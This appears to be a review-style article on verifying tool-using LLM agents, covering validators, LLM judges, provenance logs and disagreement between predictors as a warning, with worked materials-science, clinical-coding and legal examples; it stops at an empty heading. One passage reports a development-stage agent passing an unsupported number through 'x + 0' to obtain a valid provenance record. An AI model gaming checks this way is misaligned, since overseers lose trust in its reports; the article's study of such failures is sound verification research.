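# Checking Tool-Using LLM Agents with Independent Validators and Disagreement Between Predictors

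## How a tool-using agent works and where checks are added

A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. A tool-using agent is an LLM that repeatedly calls outside programs or data sources and uses what they return to choose its next step or write an answer. Companies and laboratories use such agents to repair software, query databases and run scientific calculations. The model can pick the wrong tool, misread a result or make up a number, so builders often add a validator, a component that checks the agent's calls, results or final answer before anyone accepts them. Some builders also put the same question to several predictors (models or tools that each give an answer or estimate) and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This is useful only to the extent that the predictors go wrong on different cases, because predictors that make the same mistake will agree and produce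 no warning.

The loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a model to alternate written reasoning with actions such as a Wikipedia search, and to take in each result before the next step. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added reflection, a step in which a model reviews its own output. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the agent keeps it in memory for the next try. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had models check their drafts with a search engine or a code interpreter before revising, because the models proved unreliable at validating their own results without outside feedback.

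### One question, from plan to verdict

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, divides one turn of the loop into five operations. The agent collects an observation, retrieves what it needs from memory, proposes an action, passes the proposal through a validator, and then executes it and updates its memory. Xu also recommends separating the planner, which sets out the steps and the criteria for success, from the executor, which carries them out under tighter permissions. Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, list three kinds of action (reasoning, calling a tool, reflecting) and treat writing each result into the agent's running context as a separate operation. Errors spread through this last operation because every later step works from the context, including any wrong values in it.

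Suppose a user asks whether K₃OBr, a compound of potassium, oxygen and bromine, is stable. *Crystalyse* (Nduma, Park and Walsh, 2025) describes an agent with the right tools for this question and reports a result for this compound. A plausible plan has four calls. First, a rule checker called SMACT tests whether the charges balance. They do, because three potassium ions at +1 offset one oxygen at −2 and one bromine at −1. A generative model, Chemeleon, then proposes 30 candidate crystal structures. Next, MACE-MP0 estimates the energy of each structure. It is an interatomic potential, a machine-learned model that predicts energies and forces between atoms with far less computation than quantum calculations require.

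The last call compares the best candidate with 271,617 calculated structures from the Materials Project, a public database, and returns the energy above the convex hull. This is the energy per atom that the compound would release by breaking up into the most stable mixture of competing substances. Crystalyse labels a compound stable at zero or below, metastable up to 200 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, and unstable above that. For K₃OBr the energy was 1 meV per atom, so the answer is "metastable".

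A validator can now look up the 1 meV among the stored tool outputs and reapply the threshold. The value and the recomputed label both match the answer, so the validator accepts it. If the model had written "stable", the recomputed label would have differed and the validator would have rejected the answer. Crystalyse has a gate that does the lookup. The main text describes the gate as blocking any material property without a recorded source, but according to the methods section it only logs such cases for now.

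| Step | What the log should hold | What an auditor could recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Prompts, full context, model name and version | Very little; a rerun may produce another plan |
| Charge rule | Formula, tool version, verdict | The verdict, exactly |
| Structure search | All 30 structures, settings | Nothing exact unless the files survive |
| Energy estimate | Input structures, settings, energies | The energies, up to rounding |
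| Hull comparison | Version of the reference set, result | The 1 meV and the label |
| Answer and verdict | Final text, source of each number, rule applied | Whether the text matches the tool outputs |

The structure search is difficult to check by rerunning it. On another compound, K₃Y₃Zr₃O₁₂, Crystalyse reported 65 meV per atom in its most thorough mode and 51 in a more flexible one, because the second search found a better structure. An auditor who reruns the search may therefore get a different number even if the agent did nothing wrong.

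### What a complete log settles

Crystalyse stores each property's value and unit, the tool that produced it, a hash (a short fingerprint) of the output file, and the time. To track the model's activity, the logging system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records the complete context before each model call, every tool definition and call, and every file change. It also records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, since the same name may not always refer to the same model. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) links prompts, responses and decisions to the later results that depend on them.

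One missing field in such a record can make a whole class of audit questions unanswerable. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the call. The paper allows an audit three outcomes (comply, violate, undecidable), and questions that depend on a missing field can end up undecidable. If the log for K₃OBr lacks the version of the reference set, nobody can say later whether 1 meV was the right output. The paper also grades logs by how well they resist tampering, from records that anyone can edit unnoticed, through append-only records and entries chained by hashes, to digitally signed ones.

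All of this lets an auditor trace the decision, but the decision can still be wrong. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built an agent for quantum-mechanical materials calculations, described in *DREAMS*. During development, the agent passed an unsupported number through the sum x + 0, which gave the number a valid provenance record. Their finished system has several layers of checks against such workarounds, but they still write that it "does not establish the physical correctness of a result".

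K₃OBr shows that the problem can arise even when no one tries to trick the agent. Its label depends on a difference of a single meV, and Crystalyse's energy tool gives point estimates without error bars. When Nduma and colleagues tested diamond, the tools placed it 9 meV per atom above the hull, while measurements put it roughly 15 to 30 meV per atom above graphite. That is good agreement for a fast method, but the error is still at least 6 meV per atom. An error of that size in the right direction would change "metastable" to "stable" without any sign of a fault in the log.

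### Four checks and what each relies on

**Fixed rules and recomputation.** A deterministic validator uses rules or repeated calculation, with no language model. It catches a formula whose charges do not balance, or a tool output of 1 that appears as 10 in the answer. It cannot catch a wrong energy from MACE-MP0, because rerunning the potential on the same structure gives the same wrong energy. Rules also reject good cases. When Nduma and colleagues tested SMACT on 2,087 compositions, it rejected all the unstable ones, but also about one in eight of the experimentally confirmed compounds. The test was easy, because the unstable examples all lay more than 500 meV per atom above the hull and the confirmed compounds were all charge-neutral. A rule can cover only considerations that someone thought of beforehand, and *Agentic programs* (2026), on agents in materials science, adds that fixed gates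 cannot always catch a missing physical consideration.

**Reflection by the same model.** A model asked to reread its work may notice that it wrote "stable" next to a positive hull energy, but it will probably not notice that it misunderstood the question. If the user wanted to know whether K₃OBr survives in moist air, the hull energy doesn't answer the question, and a model that first read "stable" in the thermodynamic sense is likely to do so again. Models also seem to be lenient with their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that they missed, on average, 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in someone else's.

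**An LLM judge** is a language model that decides whether another model's output is correct. It can flag claims that no rule anticipates, such as a closing remark that K₃OBr "should be easy to make" when nothing in the tool results supports it. It cannot flag a conflict with material it never received. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its retrieved passages did not allow an estimate. A judge given only the answer found no fault in three separate runs, but the same judge, when also given the passages, found the price range in the first passage.

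Kumar and colleagues then measured the effect with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items left alone, where 0.5 is chance. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Having the source mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. For K₃OBr, the judge should therefore see the tool outputs, although it would still have no way to tell that an energy among them is wrong.

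A second predictor, in this case another interatomic potential, could estimate the same energy. If it puts K₃OBr at 60 meV instead of 1 meV, at least one of the two is badly off, and the disagreement (the measured difference between their outputs) exposes an error that all three other checks would miss. This check fails when both potentials are wrong in the same way. MACE-MP0 was trained on Materials Project calculations, and a second potential trained on the same data can inherit the same faults. The result is a false agreement, in which both potentials give the same wrong answer and no warning appears. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to committees of language models, which cannot resolve errors that their members share.

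### Three meanings of "independent"

Builders describe almost any added check as independent, and they can mean quite different things by it.

In the weakest sense of independence, the check runs as a separate process without the agent's conversation history. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes three forms of this separation: a fresh context for the reviewer, no memory of earlier review rounds, and no subordination to the system under review. The same model can serve as both agent and reviewer under all three. As *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out, a verifier from the generator's own model family shares blind spots with it, so the verifier reliably misses some types of error that the generator tends to make.

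Most people probably take an "independent" check to mean one by a different model. Song includes this sense too, but cautions that a different model guarantees neither different training data nor uncorrelated errors. In Song's small experiment, with 150 errors planted in 30 documents and programs, one fresh review by the original model plus one by an outside model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer and have little to do with using a different one.

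A check can also use a different source of evidence. The auditor in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) starts from a fresh context and may use the executor's report as a guide, but it must judge completion from the files, windows and processes themselves. This gives it evidence the executor did not write, whichever model runs the auditor. A verifier can still fail if its input comes from the model it checks. In one failure in *Grading the Graders* (2026), the model being checked gave the wrong subproblems to a verifier that had passed all 42 of its unit tests. Separately written code has a similar limit. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) uses a second program to replay an agent's actions, but acknowledges that both programs follow the same written specification.

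For K₃OBr, a second LLM that reads MACE-MP0's output has the same evidence as the first. A quantum calculation on the same structure provides new evidence about the energy, and synthesizing the material in a laboratory provides another kind of evidence.

### Scoring a warning on ten cases

In a hypothetical example, an agent gives answers for ten compounds, and three later turn out to be wrong. The warning score for each answer is the gap between the predictions of two interatomic potentials, in meV per atom.

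| Compound | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 90 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong |

AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Three wrong and seven right answers make 21 pairs. A outranks all seven right answers, C outranks six, and J outranks none but ties with I. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) counts a tie as half a point, which gives 13.5 out of 21, or 0.64. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares the same pairs by confidence instead of warning and gives no credit for ties, which lowers the result to 0.62. If all ten answers were right, there would be no pairs and AUROC would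 be undefined. Rabanser and colleagues also separate AUROC from calibration, which is whether answers given with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. A gap in meV can rank cases, but its calibration can't be tested because it doesn't state a probability of success.

Selective prediction means answering only the cases that look safe and abstaining on the rest or handing them off. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's work in 1970 on when a classifier should decline to decide. Coverage is the share of cases answered, and risk is the error rate among them. Answering all ten cases gives a risk of 30%. Withholding A, B and C lowers coverage to 70% and risk to about 14% (one error in seven answers). Withholding D and E as well raises the risk to 20%, and answering only I and J raises it to 50%. The risk rises because the remaining error is J,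 a false agreement in which the potentials nearly coincide on a wrong answer, so it looks like one of the safest cases.

Abstaining also reduces the number of right answers the user gets from seven to six, because B is withheld along with A and C. *Consistency Is Not Correction* points out that a gate which only withholds answers can never raise the number of correct ones. Raising it requires replacing wrong answers, and the review budget, which is the number of cases that can be given a better check, limits how many can be replaced. With a budget of three quantum calculations, spent on the largest gaps, the reviewer examines A, B and C and finds two of the three errors, where three random picks would find 0.9 on average. If each review yields the right answer, the total rises from seven to nine. If the reviews only replace wrong answers with other wrong answers, the total stays at seven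 even though the budget is spent. Being certain to catch J, the third error, would take a budget of ten.

Uncertainty scores can usefully improve accuracy on real tool calls. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), declining the 30% of requests with the most uncertain calls raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on one of the harder task sets. The ranking of the scores also depended on the metric. One score had a lower AUROC than another but did better when 30% of requests were declined. A team that can review only a fixed share of calls should therefore compare scores at that share.

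## Reports from agents built with a separate validator

Several teams have published results for agents with a validator, and some also tested the agents without it. Interpreting these results requires knowing whether the validator checks form or truth. A check of form tests whether an output is the right kind of thing, for example whether a code exists in the official list or a molecule's atoms have a possible number of bonds. A check of truth tests whether the code is correct for the item, or whether the molecule has the desired property. Form is much easier to check, and most of the validators below check little else.

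### A real code for the wrong test

Hospitals use different names for the same laboratory tests, so to pool results, they have to match each name to a code in LOINC, an international catalogue of tests. *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes LabBridge, an agent that does this matching.

LabBridge translates a Chinese test name into English, retrieves similar catalogue entries and adds background from a web search. It gives all of this to an LLM, which picks a code in each of five parallel runs. The code with the most votes goes to a deterministic validator, which tests only whether the code has the right format and exists in the catalogue. If the code fails, the LLM receives an error message such as "code not in ontology" and tries again, for up to five rounds. LabBridge logs any cases still unresolved for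 an expert.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the LLM, LabBridge found the right code for 90% of 317 Chinese test names and 90% of 288 English ones. When Wu and colleagues removed the validator, accuracy fell to 88% on the Chinese names and stayed at 90% on the English ones. Across the five LLMs they tried, the loss was between zero and three percentage points, or at most about ten test names. On a few subsets, accuracy was a point higher without the validator. Removing translation or retrieval lowered accuracy far more. Without translation, DeepSeek-V3 got 50% of the Chinese names right, and without retrieval it got 19% of the Chinese and 7% of the English. The validator probably adds so little because the LLM chooses among retrieved catalogue entries that all exist, so it rarely produces a code that fails validation.

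The validator can accept a valid code for the wrong test. In one case, the translation service turned the Chinese for "mucus threads in urine" into "mucilaginous proteinuria", and LabBridge chose 2888-6, the code for the amount of protein in urine, instead of 51478-6, the code for mucus. Because 2888-6 is a correctly written code for a real test, it meets both of the validator's conditions. The five votes offer little protection because they all start from the same bad translation and are likely to be for the same wrong code. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the repair loop does not check meaning and warn against treating it as clinical self-correction.

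A longer catalogue makes this worse. The 90% figures come from a list of 1,487 common codes. When Wu and colleagues let LabBridge choose from the full catalogue of 104,054, accuracy dropped to 41% on the Chinese names and 39% on the English ones. Nearly all the added codes are wrong for any given name, but all of them would pass a check that the code exists.

### Valid molecules with untested properties

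Unlike LabBridge, which sends failures back for repair, the drug-design system in *VALID-Mol* (Malikussaid and Nuha, 2025) discards them. A chemist enters a goal, such as better solubility, and a molecule written as a SMILES string, which represents a chemical structure as a line of text. An LLM then proposes a modified molecule and a route for making it.

The validator has three layers. The first checks the string for illegal characters and unbalanced brackets. The second passes it to RDKit, a chemistry program that rejects impossible structures, such as a carbon atom with five bonds. The third applies RDKit to each intermediate molecule in the proposed route and requires each reaction description to be at least five characters long, which almost any word would satisfy.

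The share of valid outputs was 83.2% without the validator, 99.5% with RDKit alone, and 99.8% with all three layers. A figure close to 100% was almost guaranteed, because RDKit both filters the molecules and defines which ones count as valid. Discarding proposals also adds no good ones, whereas rewriting the prompt raised the share of usable proposals from 2.8% to 83.2%.

None of this tests whether the molecules do what the chemist asked for. In one example, the LLM added an isopropyl group to celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, to make it inhibit the enzyme COX-2 more strongly. Software predicted that 15 nanomoles per litre of the new molecule would halve the enzyme's activity, compared with 250 for celecoxib. Across ten drug targets, the predicted improvements ranged from 2.3-fold to 17.6-fold. Malikussaid and Nuha made none of these molecules and leave laboratory tests to future work.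 They note that their third layer does not show whether the reactions would work. A molecule can therefore pass every layer even if it is impractical to make and no better than the original drug.

### An inspector that reads code and one that can test it

Physical laws allow stricter checks than grammar or valency. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write constitutive models, which predict how a material resists being stretched, squeezed or sheared. Any such model of an elastic material must satisfy constraints such as that rotating the sample doesn't change its stored energy, and that this energy is zero when the sample isn't deformed.

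An LLM acting as the Creator writes the model as a Python program. Automatic checks test whether the program runs, trains on the data, makes predictions and saves its results. If it fails, it goes back to the Creator. An LLM acting as the Inspector then reads the code and judges whether it meets each of nine physical constraints. If the Inspector finds a violation, it returns the code to the Creator with its reasons. Once a model passes, the Creator gets two more rounds to improve the fit, each with a new inspection, and the most accurate of the three approved models becomes the final output. Both roles use the same underlying LLM, so the Inspector is only weakly independent of the Creator.

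Tacke and colleagues scored the models with numerical tests that try each constraint on a large sample of deformations. A failed test proves a violation, while a pass means only that the test found none. This is the share of exported models that passed every test:

| Set-up | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator alone | 90% | 47% |
| Creator and Inspector | 95% | 60% |
| Inspector can also run the numerical tests | 93% | 83% |

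Tacke and colleagues credit the two-agent design for the improvement because it appears with both LLMs. The Opus results fit this explanation poorly. Each percentage is based on about 120 models (ten runs on each of four datasets, three models per run), so the rise from 90% to 95% amounts to six models. Of the models that the Opus Inspector rejected and the researchers tested, 97% were fine, so a rejected model was no more likely to be faulty than an approved one.

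The Inspector's rejections triggered only about one extra training per run, so there were probably around 40 rejections in all. If 3% of these were justified, the Inspector caught one or two faulty models. Catching one can prevent up to three faulty exports, because the later rounds revise the earlier model, but this doesn't explain a good part of the improvement, some of which may be chance. The false alarms did little harm. Tacke and colleagues see them as errors on the safe side, and the Inspector added only about 25 cents to the cost of a run.

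The Kimi Inspector raised fewer alarms, and 63% of them were right, so catching real errors could account for most of the rise from 47% to 60%. The score rose further to 83% because the tools that the Inspector could call were the same numerical tests that produced the score. Tacke and colleagues told it to use them only when unsure, and Kimi tended to call either all of them or none. Opus usually called one or two, and in a handful of cases it was confident about a constraint that the model violated and never ran the test. A user who only wants valid models could run every test on every model and reject any that fail. Tacke and colleagues didn't do this because they wanted to measure what the LLMs themselves understand.

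A model can pass all the tests and still describe the material badly, because the constraints establish only that it could describe some elastic material. Its fit to a particular material has to be checked against measurements. The best Opus model for human brain tissue satisfied the constraints and did very well when the tissue was sheared, with an R² of 0.981 (R² measures how closely predictions follow the data, and 1 is a perfect fit). When the tissue was stretched, its R² was only 0.453, against 0.96 for the best model designed by experts. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, which restricted the agents to a mathematical description known to suit brain tissue less well.

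### Judges with search and code

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar idea on general questions. An LLM judge picks the better of two answers to the same question. Before it decides, an LLM selects the tools that suit the answers. A fact checker splits an answer into single claims and searches the web for each, a code interpreter runs programs, and a version of the interpreter checks mathematics. The judge sees the tools' findings before giving its verdict. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge without tools. The system has no retry step because it only compares answers.

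The clearest improvement came on hard programming problems. An ordinary GPT-4o judge with detailed instructions preferred the correct program in 38% of pairs, compared with 72% when it had tools. All the ordinary judges scored between 26% and 42%, worse than a coin flip. The wrong programs came from GPT-4 and the right ones from an existing collection, so the judges may have favoured a style similar to their own. Any two of these judges must have agreed on the wrong program in at least 16% of pairs, since each was wrong in at least 58%. Agreement between them would therefore have been poor evidence that a program worked. Running the program gave the judge information that did not depend on its preferences.

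On long factual answers, tools raised a GPT-4o judge with a simple prompt from 63% to 81%. But changing only the prompt, without tools, brought GPT-4o to 78%, and adding tools to that version gained two more points. Testing only the simple prompt would therefore have greatly overstated the value of the tools. On hard mathematics the results were mixed, and the best judge without tools beat every version with them. Tools also made the judges up to 9% worse on easy programming problems, where the GPT-4-class judges had been right more than 97% of the time. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running code added noise there. Their judges used older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current judges.

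The tools get closer to checking truth than a format rule does, but an LLM still decides whether the search results support a claim, and the code interpreter may write its own tests for the program it is checking. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. In nine cases the system had picked the wrong tool, for example checking facts when the better answer was a refusal on safety grounds.

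### Sending disagreement to a lawyer

Only one of these systems uses disagreement to trigger a check. *Bridging jurisdictions and legislatures* (Lipianina-Honcharenko, Drakokhrust and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which screens news articles for legal risk before publication. Five small open-weight LLMs read each article twice, once with guidance on Ukrainian law and once with guidance on EU law. On each reading, every model gives a risk score from 0 to 10 and a reason. The system takes the median of the five scores under each body of law and keeps the higher one. A score of 8 or more means "critical", and anything below 4 means "safe". The system also calculates the standard deviation of the five scores, and a high value is a reason to send the article to a lawyer.

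The system checks form by requiring each answer to be in a fixed machine-readable format. If it can't read an answer, it records an error and may enter a risk score of 0, which treats a formatting error as a judgment that the article carries no risk. Suppose the five scores for an article should be 9, 8, 8, 7 and 7, which gives a median of 8 and a "critical" label. If the system records one of the 8s as 0, the median falls to 7 and the article is no longer critical. The standard deviation rises from about 0.7 to 3.2, so a lawyer might still see the article, but only because of the formatting error. If all five answers are unreadable and recorded as 0, the models appear to agree perfectly that the article carries no risk. The system logs format errors separately, so an operator could catch this, but not from the score alone.

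On 288 articles, the combined score differed from the lawyers' score by 0.86 points on average, compared with 1.04 for the best single model. The lawyers considered 79 of the articles critical. The system put five of these in a lower class, including one it labelled safe.

Combining five scores helped, but these results do not show that disagreement works as a warning. Lipianina-Honcharenko and colleagues set no fixed threshold for the standard deviation and did not measure how many articles would go to a lawyer. They also do not report whether the models disagreed more on the articles the system got wrong. The scores for the five missed articles would be especially informative, because if they were close together, these were false agreements and the warning would have missed them too.

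### Where the right answers came from

The scores above also depend on who or what decided which outputs were right, and in three of the five studies that source overlapped with the system under test.

| System | Source of the right answers | Overlap with the system |
|---|---|---|
| LabBridge | Two graduate students and a senior physician | None apparent |
| VALID-Mol | RDKit for validity, software predictions for binding | RDKit is also the validator |
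| Creator and Inspector | Numerical tests of the constraints | One version of the Inspector can run the same tests |
| Legal-risk ensemble | Ten legal experts | They saw the system's verdicts, and two are co-authors |
| Judges with tools | Known solutions and planted errors | None apparent |

The legal experts entered their scores on a sheet that also showed the system's score and reasoning, which would tend to pull their judgement towards the system's. The sheet also asked which model had given the best explanation, and the study counted a blank answer as agreement with the system's choice. The reported 95.1% accuracy in choosing the best explanation is therefore probably too high.

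LabBridge's reference was more independent but shaky. The two students chose the same code for only 63.4% of the test names, mostly because they disagreed about the type of specimen, such as serum or plasma. A single physician settled the rest. Wu and colleagues note that the 90% accuracy shows that LabBridge agrees with this physician, not that it outperforms people. They also can't rule out that the LLMs had seen some of the English data during training.

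The parts that combine several answers received the least testing. Wu and colleagues removed four components of LabBridge one at a time, but never replaced the five votes with a single answer. A close vote could also have served as a warning, since a code that wins three to two seems less certain than one that wins five to nothing, but they did not compare the accuracy of close and unanimous votes. The legal study already has the data to test disagreement as a warning, because its system stores all five scores and the experts scored the same articles.

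All five teams also tested their own designs, which gave them many chances to make choices that favoured the system. Findeis and colleagues report the tasks on which their tools made things worse, and Tacke and colleagues report the false alarms in enough detail for a reader to question the main result. Still, five systems are a small sample, and teams are probably more likely to publish a validator that seemed to help.

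A broader survey by Pham and Hy (2026), *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, supports the same conclusion. They reviewed 109 agents and closely related systems in fields such as genomics, protein design and drug discovery. They record whether a system has a verification step separately from whether anyone has shown that its results are reliable, because a system can easily have the first without the second. They rate the evidence for reliability on five levels: an illustrative output, a demonstrated run, a computation that others can replay, a scientific evaluation of the results, and a prospective test, in which someone tries out a new output from the agent in practice.

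Pham and Hy find that planning and tool use have advanced faster than replayable computation, external validation and prospective testing. None of the five systems above reports a prospective test. Testing VALID-Mol prospectively would mean making some of the proposed molecules and measuring how they bind. A prospective test of LabBridge would be much cheaper. A hospital that had no part in the study could give its test names to the agent and to human coders who do not see the agent's answers.

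## What agreement and disagreement can show in theory

Disagreement was not tested as a warning in the legal-risk ensemble, but arithmetic alone shows some of what a test could find. Two predictors that answer yes or no can both be right, both be wrong, or disagree. A warning appears only when they disagree, so its value depends on how accurate each predictor is and how much their errors overlap.

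### Two predictors and a thousand decisions

Suppose predictors A and B answer the same yes/no question in each case, and A is wrong on a share p₁ of cases and B on a share p₂. When both are wrong, they agree, because the question has only one wrong answer. The false-agreement rate, FA, is the share of cases where this happens. If the errors were independent, meaning that a mistake by A made a mistake by B neither more nor less likely, FA would be p₁ × p₂.

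The error correlation, ρ, measures how far the real overlap departs from this. Score each predictor 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The covariance of the two scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is FA, and the covariance is FA − p₁p₂. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

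FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of language models that judge the same claims. It counts only one kind of error, accepting a false claim, but the derivation holds for any yes/no decisions.

The error rates also limit FA, whatever the correlation. Both predictors can't be wrong together more often than the better one is wrong at all. And if p₁ and p₂ add up to more than 1, some overlap is unavoidable, as it was for the LLM judges that, without tools, preferred the wrong program in most pairs. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds:

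max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Disagreement exposes a fraction 1 − FA/min(p₁, p₂) of the better predictor's errors. This fraction is zero when the other predictor makes all the same errors.

In this example, A and B make the same 1,000 decisions, and A is wrong on 50 and B on 100. The table shows four degrees of overlap between their errors. The 0.36 value is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for two models from the same family.

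| | No overlap (ρ = −0.08) | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.36 | Greatest overlap (ρ = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, no warning | 0 | 5 | 29 | 50 |
| Cases flagged | 150 | 140 | 93 | 50 |
| A's errors among the flagged cases | 50 | 45 | 21 | 0 |
| Agreed answers | 850 | 860 | 907 | 950 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 5.3% |

As the overlap grows, warnings become rarer and less informative about A. With independent errors, about a third of the flagged cases are errors by A, and at ρ = 0.36 less than a quarter are. At the greatest overlap, A is right in every flagged case, so the agreed answers are wrong slightly more often (5.3%) than A's answers overall (5%).

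An operator without the right answers can count disagreements, but can't tell from that count how often both predictors are wrong. Two better predictors, wrong on 3.2% and 6.5% of cases and with independent errors, would also disagree on about 93 of 1,000 decisions. They would both be wrong on about two of the 907 decisions they agree on, compared with 29 for A and B. A fall in disagreement can therefore mean that the predictors have improved or that they have started to make the same mistakes. If the operator knows both error rates from a labelled sample, they can calculate FA by subtracting the disagreement rate from p₁ + p₂ and halving the result.

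Low correlation isn't enough to make B a good choice either. Suppose the operator replaces B with a predictor whose errors correlate only 0.2 with A's but which is wrong on 20% of cases. The two are then wrong together on 27 decisions, hardly fewer than before, and the number of flagged cases rises from 93 to 195.

### When there are many possible answers

With more than two possible answers, two wrong predictors may still disagree, because they can choose different wrong answers. The formula above then gives the rate at which both are wrong, and false agreement includes only the cases where both choose the same wrong answer.

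*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% when a shuffle paired their answers to different questions. If 70% of the 29 shared errors in the example with ρ = 0.36 were identical, 20 would stay hidden and the other nine would raise a warning. Disagreement would then expose 30 of A's 50 errors instead of 21.

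The more possible answers there are, the less likely two predictors are to choose the same wrong one by chance. LabBridge's catalogue is long, so when two runs agree on a wrong code, the error probably has a common cause, such as a mistranslated test name.

Numerical predictions almost never coincide exactly, so disagreement becomes a distance, for example the variance of the predictions. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a panel of J judges that score the same response. In their simplest case, each score is the true quality plus an error c that all the judges share, plus a separate error u for each judge. If these errors are independent and average out to zero, then:

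- the variance of the average score's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- the expected disagreement is Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

Adding judges reduces the effect of their separate errors but never brings the variance of the average below Var(c). The shared error does not affect how much the judges disagree, so their average can be good or bad whether they agree closely or disagree strongly.

Nobody can recover the shared error from the scores alone. Suppose two interatomic potentials put K₃OBr at 1 and 5 meV per atom above the hull. If the true value is 3, one is 2 too low and the other 2 too high. If it is 43, both are about 40 too low. The predictions, and the gap of 4 between them, are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab's proof generalizes this example by showing that adding any amount to the true value and subtracting it from every error leaves all the scores unchanged. Telling the two cases apart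 takes outside evidence or an assumption about the errors.

A shared error does less harm if the user only needs the difference between two estimates. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six language models estimate how people in 12 countries answer survey questions. If every model overstates support for an option by ten points in every country, the error cancels when two countries are compared. Zerhoudi estimated the models' constant bias from seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The models' disagreement did not change, because subtracting the same number from every prediction does not affect the gaps between them.

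The same applies to energies. A constant offset per atom cancels when the same potential is used to compare two structures. But Crystalyse compares the potential's energy for K₃OBr with stored quantum calculations, so an offset in the potential would remain in the answer.

### Predictors that work from the same picture

Shared errors often come from a shared input. Suppose 100 Chinese test names reach LabBridge's model in the same English wording. Of these, 70 refer to mucus and 30 to protein, and nothing else in the input distinguishes them. No way of combining votes can then be expected to get more than 70 right, however many runs are added, and a system that always answers "protein" gets only 30 right.

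In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) prove this for any number of agents whose outputs depend on the truth only through one shared representation, such as the translation here. They also prove that the votes would follow the same pattern if the 70 and the 30 changed places, so no statistic of the votes, including unanimity, can separate a right consensus from a wrong one. A single shared representation is a strong assumption. Predictors with different inputs or training data share only part of what they work from, and the proof does not cover information that only one of them has.

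Predictors can share a blind spot even when they all have the relevant information. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict how a T-shaped block moves when a simulated robot pushes it. When they made the floor slippery partway through a run, the error in the predicted position rose 2.8-fold, while disagreement among the networks fell by about a quarter. A change in lighting, which has no effect on the motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The images contained evidence of the slippery floor because they showed the block continuing to slide, but the networks used only the block's position and ignored how it had responded to earlier pushes. Khan and Šiljak infer that a more varied ensemble would not fix this if its members still ignored the same evidence.

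Checking a random sample of the cases that raise no warning does work, under any assumption about the agents. Chang and Zhang consider agents that screen items for a human expert, who normally sees only what the agents pass on. In their example, AI reviewers pass on 200 of 1,000 submitted papers. If experts also read a random 192 of the other 800, they can estimate what share of submissions are acceptable papers that the reviewers missed, to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The sample does not need to grow with the number of agents. For the 1,000 decisions above, checking 100 random agreed answers would find about three errors on average at ρ = 0.36, and fewer than one if the errors were independent.

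Overlap between the agents also becomes informative once an expert has judged what they selected. In the same example, two AI reviewers each nominate 30 acceptable papers that nobody else nominates, and both nominate six more that a third reviewer does not. If one reviewer nominating a paper doesn't make the other less likely to nominate it, the reviewers together missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers. Such a small overlap would be very unlikely if they had found most of the acceptable papers. The calculation doesn't work for specialists in different fields, because they would rarely nominate the same paper even if they missed nothing.

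### What voting and routing can gain

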